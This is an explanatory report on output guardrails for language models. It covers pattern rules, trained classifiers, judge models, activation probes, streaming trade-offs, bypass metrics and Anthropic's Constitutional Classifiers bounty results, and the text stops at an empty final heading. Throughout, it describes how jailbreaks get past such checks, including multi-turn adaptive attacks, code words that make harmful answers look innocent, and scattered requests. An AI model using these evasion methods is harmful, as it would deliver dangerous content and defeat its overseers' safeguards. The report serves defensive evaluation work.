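# How well output guardrails protect AI systems when they are the only defence

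## What an output guardrail is and how it works

An output guardrail is a program, separate from the language model, that checks the model's output and blocks, edits or replaces text that breaks a rule. Most developers put their models through safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings (jailbreaks) that get harmful answers out of trained models. A guardrail can keep such an answer from the user even after the model has written it.

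The rules differ between operators. A bank's customer-service bot may only need to keep phone numbers out of its replies, while an AI laboratory may want to withhold help with biological weapons. Guardrails also differ in which text they check. An input guardrail checks the user's request before the model answers, and an exchange classifier checks the output together with the request. Vendors often sell input and output checks as one product, and researchers often test them side by side, so a reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which text the guardrail checked.

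### From request to reply

Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the manual for a commercial service that routes traffic to language models, describes a typical arrangement. Input guardrails check the request first. If they all allow it, the model writes an answer, and the output guardrails check it before the customer's application receives it. For both input and output, the operator can set up to three blocking checks, which run in parallel, and one editing check, which runs after them.

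Most answers pass the guardrail unchanged. An editing check can redact part of an answer, for example by replacing an email address with a placeholder. A blocking check ends the request, and the application receives an error message instead of the answer. Blocking only prevents delivery. The model has already written the answer, and if the operator keeps logs, the raw text stays in them.

Some services send a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this with Claude Fable 5. When one of its classifiers flags a biology request, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that answered. In a later version of its help page on these fallbacks, Anthropic says that cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. According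 to that version, the checks also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so content that the user never typed can cause a block.

Operators also have to decide what happens when the check breaks. Databricks allows each guardrail call two attempts of 15 seconds, and blocks the request if the call fails, times out or returns something unreadable. Engineers call this failing closed. Microsoft's Azure service fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes when the filter is down, and the only trace is an error entry that the developer has to look for. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running checks inside a live model, lets the operator choose. If the filter is the only defence, failing open leaves the system unprotected whenever the filter is down.

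### The main kinds of check

The oldest kind of check, and the one that needs the least compute, is a list of word and pattern rules that a text either matches or doesn't. These rules work well for things with a fixed shape, such as phone numbers, card numbers or a known forbidden phrase. They are also easy to inspect, since anyone can read the list. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, described a production system of this type in which each rule has two patterns and fires only when both have appeared. He ran two implementations through 101,653 test cases and found no disagreement with the written policy. The tests measured only whether the implementations follow the policy. Frost doesn't claim that the policy covers all harmful text or resists paraphrase, and he leaves look-alike characters from other alphabets out of scope. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey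 of guardrails with its own experiments, describes the same weakness in fixed patterns, which don't match new kinds of attack.

A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from labelled examples to give text a probability or a grade. The classifiers in Azure's filter grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. The operator sets a threshold, the score at which the guardrail starts to act. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default threshold is medium for both prompts and answers, so text graded low goes through. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that no pattern would match, but it tends to miss harm outside its categories and text unlike its training examples.

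How well such classifiers do depends heavily on the test, so a single accuracy figure quoted without its test set is close to useless. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) collects published F1 scores for common guard models, which are language models retrained to sort text into safe and unsafe. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were right, and runs up to 100. On model answers, Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B scores 89.8 on one test collection, XSTest, and 45.2 on another, Safe-RLHF. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.4 and 88.7 for the same guard on collections with the same names. The two papers presumably selected or labelled the Safe-RLHF items differently.

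A second language model can also act as judge without any special training. The operator writes the policy in ordinary English, and the system sends it to the judge with the text to check. In the Databricks service, the judge returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence between 0 and 1, although any "yes" blocks the text however low the confidence. Other systems ask for a score, say from 0 to 100, and apply a threshold to it. A judge can distinguish a news report about violence from a threat, which pattern rules cannot do. The violations it misses depend a lot on what the operator shows it. The Databricks judge receives one message at a time, without the earlier conversation, so Databricks warns that it cannot detect gradual escalation over several messages. Each check also requires an extra call to a language model.

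Probes take a different input altogether. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at every token, its activations, and these carry a good deal of information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the recipe. The model processes the text as usual, and the system collects the activations from one middle layer, written $X$. The probe computes a raw score $f(X)$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$. If

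$$\sigma(f(X) + b) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, the system intervenes. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, the only extra work is the probe itself.

Google has put probes of this type into its public Gemini products. The published study covers only cyberattacks, and only requests, not the model's answers. Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the design, and the methods did little against attackers who adapted. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use one. A probe is a separate program with its own threshold and its own errors, and operators use it the way they use other guardrails, although by a strict reading it is hardly "outside" the model.

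*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a probe with language-model judges. The team, at Reflection AI, trained a probe with about 350,000 adjustable numbers on the company's own model, Beam, and tested it on long records of the model working as an agent, running commands and using tools as well as talking. They cut the records into short chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. They set each method's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless records in a calibration set. At those thresholds, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and a judge built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. In one record, the user presented the destruction of a company's billing data as routine housekeeping. The probe flagged both the request and the model's response, while the judge flagged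 neither.

On short, isolated requests, however, all three judges the researchers tried did better than the probe when only a few false alarms were allowed, so neither kind of check is better in every case. Alfano and colleagues also found that their probe caught harmful requests more reliably than harmful assistance by the model. This is a weakness in an output guardrail, which most needs to catch the harmful assistance. Developers often start with a probe, which takes little compute, and pass doubtful cases to a language model.

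### Finished answers and streamed answers

A guardrail that checks a finished answer has the most text to judge, but it makes the user wait. NVIDIA, which sells guardrail software as well as chips, timed 20 requests to GPT-4o in *Working with Streaming Output*. The first words arrived after 3.68 seconds on average when the system held back the whole answer, and after 0.55 seconds when it streamed the answer, sending text while the model was still generating it. The streaming run used the stream_first option, so the faster figure probably describes text that was sent before its check had finished. Databricks avoids this problem by rejecting streaming requests on any service that has output guardrails.

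Once text has gone out, nobody can call it back. The order of operations therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the check, and Frost gives a harmless worked example. Suppose a rule forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" from appearing in the same answer, and the model's text arrives in four pieces:

1. The piece "color" arrives. The word matches for now, but the other word is absent, so the piece goes out.
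2. The letter "s" and a space arrive. The text now reads "colors", a different word, and the match disappears.
3. "color" arrives again, this time with a space after it, which settles the match. The piece goes out.
4. "shape" arrives. Both words are present, and the guardrail withholds this piece and ends the stream.

A program that sent each piece before checking it would also detect the forbidden combination at the fourth step, but only after the user had seen it. Even the correct version shows the user everything before the last piece. It also blocks "shape" without waiting for the next letter, which might have turned the word into "shapes" and made the block a mistake.

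The usual compromise is to buffer the output, checking each stretch of text before releasing it. Azure does this by default, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, and Amazon's Bedrock service does much the same. Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode that sends text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, but that is roughly 150 to 200 words, enough to hold the useful part of many harmful answers. Microsoft advises that the application then remove the text from the screen, which helps users who came across it by accident but does little against someone who wanted it and has already copied it. Amazon's asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

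The size of the pieces also affects accuracy. *FreoStream* (2026) describes guards that give a verdict on every token, using the user's request and the answer so far, and notes that they are handicapped by not having the rest of the answer. When Yu and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard-7B on their own test collection, it had an F1 of 95.4 on complete answers. When it read the same kind of material in growing pieces, each check was another chance for error, and it raised a false alarm at some point in 45% of the safe answers.

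SentGuard checks answers sentence by sentence, and its training included unfinished answers. The model writes the next sentence while the guard checks the current one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Averaged over five test collections, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On its developers' own collection, it caught only 55% of unsafe answers at the first sentence and 90% by the second. The user would therefore have seen the first sentence of roughly a third of those unsafe answers before the block, though that sentence may have contained nothing harmful.

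### Four measures and one worked table

Bypass rate is the share of harmful items the guardrail lets through. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer from the whole system. False positive rate is the share of harmless items the guardrail blocks. Added delay is the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it.

A guardrail's bypass rate, the share of attacks it lets through, can be much higher than the attack success rate, the share that succeed. Wang and colleagues ran nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 with its own safety training. With no guardrail, 23.7% of attempts succeeded on average. When they added an early version of Llama Guard to check the prompts, it let 70.4% of the attacks through, but only 22.7% succeeded because the model itself refused most of the attacks that got through.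 Someone who saw only the 22.7% might credit the guardrail with protection that came from the model's safety training.

The same guard reading the model's answers has a bypass rate of 22.5% in the same study, which looks far better than 70.4%. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers divided by. They counted missed harmful answers as a share of all attempts, including the many that the model had refused. A simple formula separates the two layers:

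$$\text{attack success rate} = h \times b,$$

where $h$ is the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer out of the model and $b$ is the share of those harmful answers that the guardrail lets through. With $h$ at 23.7% and the final rate at 22.5%, $b$ comes out at about 95%. The figure is rough, since three of the nine attacks generated fresh prompts for each set-up, but it suggests that this guard stopped very little of what the model actually got wrong.

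Changing the threshold to lower the bypass rate raises the false positive rate. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe at two thresholds on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. The table applies the rates they measured to an imaginary batch of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, with the results rounded to whole outputs. Because they measured these rates on requests, applying them to outputs only illustrates the arithmetic.

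| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs blocked | 68 | 79 |
| Harmful outputs delivered | 32 | 21 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | 20 | 57 |
| Harmless outputs delivered | 980 | 943 |
| Bypass rate | 32% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Share of blocked outputs that were harmful | 77% | 58% |

Lowering the threshold stops 11 more harmful outputs and blocks 37 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful outputs could do and who would be denied the harmless ones. The last row makes the guardrail look better than it would in ordinary use, where far fewer than one in eleven outputs are harmful. If the same 100 harmful outputs were among 100,000 harmless ones, the high threshold would block 2,000 harmless outputs to stop 68 harmful ones.

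The false positive rate also depends on the kind of traffic. At the lower threshold, the same probe flagged 5.7% of the harmless security requests but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, so a vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

Added delay is the simplest of the four to define, but it also depends on the arrangement. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, an average answer had 16 pieces and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the model for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Running each check while the model wrote the next piece cut this to 36 milliseconds at ordinary writing speeds, because the user waited only for the last check. Wang and colleagues observed a negative delay in some cases with an input guardrail, because blocking a request saves the time the model would have spent answering it.

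### What "sole defence" means in practice

A guardrail is the sole defence when every harmful output it misses reaches the user. In the formula, $h$ is then close to 1, so the attack success rate is roughly the bypass rate on harmful answers. Several common arrangements come close to this, though few operators would describe their own system this way.

An output guardrail can be the only defence when the model behind it has little safety training. A company might download an open model whose makers did not train it to refuse, or whose refusals someone has since trained away. A strong enough attack can also leave the guardrail as the only defence for a well-trained model. X-Teaming, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues ran, works over several messages and adjusts to the replies it gets. It drew harmful answers from a Llama model with no guard in 91% of attempts. With each of three different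 guards checking the model's answers, the figure was 95% or 96%. The safety training contributed almost nothing against that attack, and adding a guard made no visible difference. The model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and other models may resist the attack better.

Another is an application that relies on one purchased filter. Its developer inherits the vendor's categories, thresholds and behaviour during outages. Azure's four standard categories don't cover fraud or malicious code, for instance, and a developer who doesn't check for the error entry will not know when the filter was down. Microsoft separately monitors the service for abuse, but it does so after the fact, which does not stop a given answer from going out.

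The stakes are highest when only a classifier keeps a dangerous capability from the public. Anthropic, for example, released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the two are identical except that Fable does not answer prompts on subjects such as security and biology, and gives degraded help with building advanced AI. At the launch Anthropic warned that without safeguards people could misuse Fable's abilities in areas like cybersecurity. Fable, the version the public uses, still has the dangerous knowledge, and the safeguards restrict access to it. There are at least two layers of defence, since Anthropic's developer guide distinguishes a block by a classifier from a refusal by the model itself, but only the classifier protects against requests that the model would answer.

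Leading laboratories generally combine defences in this way, so evidence about any single layer is indirect. For example, Alfano and colleagues tested a probe from Reflection AI by taking attacks that had already beaten Beam's existing safeguards and checking afterwards which ones the probe would have flagged by the end of the answer. The attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, which implies that the probe missed about 7% of the recorded successes. Most published work gets no closer to testing a single layer, but this test has two gaps. The attacks had all passed through Beam's other safeguards, so they are a selected sample of what a model without those safeguards would face. The attacking program also received no feedback from the probe, so it could not search for attacks the probe misses. Even so, 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour in the test had at least one successful attack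 that the probe did not flag.

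## Reading the answer alone or together with the question

An output guardrail that checks only the model's answer has less information than an exchange classifier, which also reads the question. This probably makes little difference in most conversations, but it matters when a user tells the model how to word its answer. The most direct evidence of how much it matters comes from two Anthropic studies. The first used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the output. The second, a year later, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. Paid testers attacked both arrangements. Neither study tested an output classifier on its own, so any conclusion drawn from them about a sole defence is partly inference.

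### From written rules to two classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that each defeat the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon would need good answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on only one question is therefore much less dangerous than a universal one.

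Their method starts from a "constitution", a document in plain English with two lists of topics. One list covers forbidden content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The other covers permitted content, including topics close to the forbidden ones, such as high-school chemistry and the safe storage of household products. The team turned the lists into training data in four steps:

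1. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests on the topics in both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and a language model filters out any refusals.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.
4. For the first version of the system, a language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

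Adding examples generated from the list of permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry more precisely.

The input classifier is a language model that reads the request and predicts a verdict. The output classifier reads only the model's answer and gives a new score after every token, so that the system can stream the answer and cut it off partway. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If $z_k$ is the raw score after token $k$, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, the classifier's estimate during training is

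$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_k) + \omega \max_{j \le k} \sigma(z_j).$$

The second term is the highest score so far. It matches how the system works in use, where one score above the threshold permanently ends the answer. Training on the highest score alone was unstable because only one token in each text then supplies a signal. The team therefore began with $\omega = 0$, which uses each token's own score, and raised it to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. A design that predicts a verdict in words was slightly more accurate on outputs, but the team chose the scoring design because it made streaming simpler.

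Sharma and colleagues knew that a model can write its answer in a private code, so they trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code or otherwise ask for output nobody could understand without the request. From the start, then, the output classifier depended on the input classifier for answers that can't be understood on their own.

### Who tried to break the pair

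The team recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. The researchers used logs and surveys to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they report "over 3,000" hours. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer on a checklist of technical details.

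None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One appeared to, but only because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A fault like this, which releases an answer the classifier has correctly flagged, is a risk for any output guardrail.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes the result less impressive. The small increases in refusals and computing that people usually quote for Constitutional Classifiers belong to a later system, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, the later system's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model alone, a difference of about 19 conversations that could be due to chance. It needed 23.7% more computing. In the paper, no human testers attacked this later system. Against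 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In 1.17% of attacks, it blocked the output only after harmful content had gone out.

The refusal rate also varied between sets of questions. Among real user questions about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would otherwise have answered. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% in an easier test.

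In February 2025, a public challenge invited people to try to make a usable version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the challenge, reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

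The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because a technique that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. This is a fair criticism of the first study, although the paper does report partial successes. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the testers' prompts with parts of the defence removed. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% with safety training. It fell to 2% with the input classifier added and to 0.5% with both classifiers. They don't report a rate for the output classifier without the input classifier, which would be the most useful figure for judging an output guardrail used alone.

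### Why an answer can look harmless by itself

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses that further testing had exposed in the input and output classifiers. The input classifier can miss a request that an attacker scatters in harmless-looking pieces through a long text, because the model puts the pieces together only when it answers. The output classifier can miss a harmful answer that uses code words. In Anthropic's example, an answer about how to use "food flavorings" looks like cooking advice when read by itself, but it gives instructions for a chemical process if the user has arranged with the model that food flavorings stand for chemical reagents.

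Write $a$ for the answer and $q$ for the question. An output guardrail computes a score from $a$ alone. When the same answer follows an honest question about cookery and a coded question about chemistry, the guardrail gives it the same score both times, and must block both or neither. The best score it could possibly give is an average over all the questions that might have led to that answer:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid a) = \sum_q P(\text{harmful} \mid q, a)\,P(q \mid a).$$

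If one in 10,000 such answers comes from a coded conversation, the most accurate harm score for each is 0.0001. A threshold low enough to stop the harmful answer would also block the 9,999 harmless ones. A larger classifier or more training data would not help, because the answer doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

A disguise that can be decoded only with the question is the worst case, and most disguises are easier to detect. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many can be decoded from the answer alone, and an answer full of strange symbols is itself suspicious. Disguise can also make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that split up the request and disguised the output, and to 49% under another. Neither disguise depended on the question, so we can't tell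 from these figures how much a "food flavorings" code would worsen the answer.

The drop in performance that jailbreaks cause is also unlikely to protect anyone for long. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop for 28 jailbreaks and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

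### An exchange classifier against the older pair

The exchange classifier first checks the request alone. Then, as the model writes, the classifier checks the answer in small batches of tokens, reading each batch together with the whole conversation before it. The system stores its computation on the earlier text and reuses it for each new batch. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifier already did this well, and used it without special training. The exchange classifier also helps against scattered requests, because the answer often brings the pieces together.

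The researchers again paid testers to compare the designs, this time using eight questions. They counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This measure also includes some of the partial successes that worried Willison. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older pair in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. Only one technique worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

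The number of vulnerabilities found per query fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems had been equally strong and the 15 vulnerabilities had been spread at random across all the queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. This calculation treats queries as independent, but they aren't, because testers build on what has worked. The 100-hour figure comes from a single case.

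The two systems also guarded different models, with the pair protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protecting Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the comparison, because the earlier study showed that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The figures from that study support their argument, since safety training lowered the attack success rate only from 16% to 14%, while the classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. But those figures are for an older model, and a change of model could affect the result in either direction. Opus 4 might refuse more, or it might follow a complicated jailbreak better and give the attacker a fuller answer.

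The difference in classifier size seems more serious. In the older pair, a language model smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the outputs. The new system used a classifier built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which made it cost 50% more to run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model rather than from adding the question. The study did not test the larger classifier on the answer alone, which would have been a cleaner comparison.

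### A cascade and a probe to cut the cost

Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, and most conversations are plainly harmless. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, which works in two steps:

1. A small classifier checks every exchange. If it finds nothing suspicious, the answer goes through.
2. If it flags the exchange, a larger classifier checks it again, and only this classifier can block the answer.

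A false alarm at the first step uses some extra compute but doesn't bother the user, so the operator can set the first threshold low. It has to be low, because the larger classifier never checks the harmful exchanges that the small one lets through. In this system, the small classifier sent about 10% of traffic onward. It used about a third as much compute as the larger one, so if a check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit, the average exchange takes $1/3 + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$ units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but more efficient software and a newer large classifier alone account for a threefold reduction, so only part of the saving comes from the cascade.

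Since most of the remaining cost lay in the first step, the team replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. At each token $t$, the system collects the activations from all of the guarded model's layers into one long list, $\psi_t$. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

The result $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The activations at each token depend on the whole conversation up to that point, so the probe is an exchange classifier even though it receives no text. It also takes very little compute. By the paper's estimate for Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

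A single odd word can push $z_t$ up for a moment, and in a streaming system one false alarm is enough to end the answer. In training, the team therefore averaged the score over the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

With a window of four tokens, for example, raw scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, which gives a probability of 27%. Without averaging, the third token alone would have given 99%. Four scores of 3 in a row average 3, or 95%, so steady evidence of harm still sets off the alarm. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, so it has to store only one number.

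Training has another difficulty. The labels say whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to judge it token by token. Take two answers with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's error by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

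where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 148 times as much as a token with a score of −3. The probe can treat the innocent opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, nearly as low as against a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Because the exchanges were recorded, the testers were not adapting their attempts to the probe.

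In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can cancel a moderate alarm from the probe. The table compares the four designs.

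| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 test queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

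The saving in computing is the clearest result. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 needs. The refusal figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38 points in the first study. That earlier figure came from a different system and a small sample. Compared with the team's own version of the older pair, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than either of the two designs before it.

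### What it means that testers found nothing

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but a test of the same size might have found no universal jailbreak in the older pair either. In 695,000 queries, testers of the older pair found four techniques that worked on all eight questions. At that rate, the 198,000 queries made to the final system would turn up about one such technique on average, and none roughly a third of the time.

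Pooling the three designs that check the whole exchange gives a somewhat firmer comparison. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older pair, a split that favourable would happen by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and helped participants by giving them practice questions with the grading checklists. It replaced half of the target questions too, which could have made the task harder or easier.

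An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented the cascade as the production-grade system and reported that, in more than 560,000 queries, no attack had drawn answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an undefended model's. A footnote in the later paper adds that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The first result does not rule out the second, because a bounty programme measures only what its participants find for the money and time on offer, and other people may have more of both.

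Government testers had already had similar success with earlier versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US and UK government AI testing institutes found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to restructure the safeguard instead of patching it. The testers could see the classifiers' scores and had access to unprotected models, which few real attackers would. By May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that the strongest automated attack got past the company's deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, with little loss in answer quality.

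### What follows for a guardrail that checks only outputs

Every technique that beat the older pair of classifiers also got a harmful answer past the output classifier. If Anthropic had removed only the input classifier, all 13 high-risk vulnerabilities would still have worked, and so presumably would some of the attempts that the input classifier had stopped. The pair's record is therefore the most favourable estimate these studies allow of how well its output classifier would work alone. An operator who dropped the input classifier could recover some of the lost protection by setting a stricter threshold for outputs, but this would not stop answers that look harmless when read without the question.

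Sharma and colleagues trained output classifiers that did better on attack styles left out of the training data than on styles included in it. They suggest this is because an unfamiliar question may still lead to a familiar kind of harmful answer, and because the unfamiliar attacks more often made the model write clumsily, which probably helped the classifiers flag its answers.

Independent work confirms that the answer is worth checking. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained five guard models on 41,944 question-and-answer pairs they collected from seven open models. When four of the guards were given only the question, fewer than half of the exchanges they flagged were unsafe. Adding the answer raised that share to between 58% and 64%. The fifth guard, based on Llama Guard 3, was close to useless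 without the answer and the best of the five with it. About the first third of an answer gave most of the benefit. However, Mishra and colleagues never tested a guard on the answer alone, so their results support adding the answer to an input guardrail but don't show how much worse an output guardrail does without the question.

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) compares filtering the input, the response and both in two chat settings, which is closer to the choice an operator actually faces. Filtering only the response wrongly blocked the fewest harmless requests, but it exposed users to more harmful content than filtering both. It also could not prevent actions the model had already taken with a tool, such as deleting a file.

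Adding the question also has a drawback, because the attacker writes it. An exchange classifier processes text that the attacker may have written to mislead it, while an output-only classifier receives that text only if the model repeats it. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator could run both classifiers together, but they used the exchange classifier alone for simplicity. Their figures therefore don't show whether an output-only check would have caught anything the exchange classifier missed.

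## How often guardrails are bypassed

In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens requests, had a bypass rate of 0% on 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 100% on 315 harmful questions in Bengali. Most guardrails vary less between tests, but a published rate can also depend heavily on how hard the attacker tried and what counted as a success.

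### Thirteen set-ups in front of one model

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups, each in front of the same Llama model and against the same nine kinds of jailbreak. They counted an attempt as a success only if GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored the answer 5 out of 5 for harm. Six of the nine kinds use fixed prompts, so the requests were the same for every guardrail. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged across those six kinds, with a separate column for the adaptive attack X-Teaming. It leaves out the other two kinds, which also generate fresh prompts.

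| Guardrail | Text it checked | Six attacks with fixed prompts | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | Request | 9.1% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | Request and answer | 8.8% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard | Request | 6.5% | 91% |
| WildGuard | Request | 5.0% | 96% |
| WildGuard | Request and answer | 5.4% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | Request | 4.2% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner | Request and answer | 3.7% | 95% |
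| GradientCuff | Request, using the model's internals | 4.3% | 64% |
| SmoothLLM | Altered copies of the request, and the answers to them | 20.7% | 85% |

GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, did best on the fixed prompts. When it read the model's answer as well as the prompt, it cut the attack success rate from 10.0% to 3.7%. It therefore let through about 37% of the model's harmful answers, compared with 54% for WildGuard and 88% for Llama Guard. These percentages are the closest the study comes to showing how each guard would perform as the only defence, because they exclude attacks that the model itself refused.

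Each figure in the X-Teaming column comes from only 100 harmful goals, so the gap between 91% and 96% could easily be due to chance. GradientCuff did better than the other guards, but it failed in nearly two-thirds of attempts, and it needs access to the model's internals.

SmoothLLM, which makes slightly garbled copies of each request and compares the model's answers, made attacks succeed more often on the fixed prompts. It works well against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, but one attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages succeeded 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM and 22.7% without it. The garbling presumably also disrupted the model's refusals.

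### What 18 guard models missed

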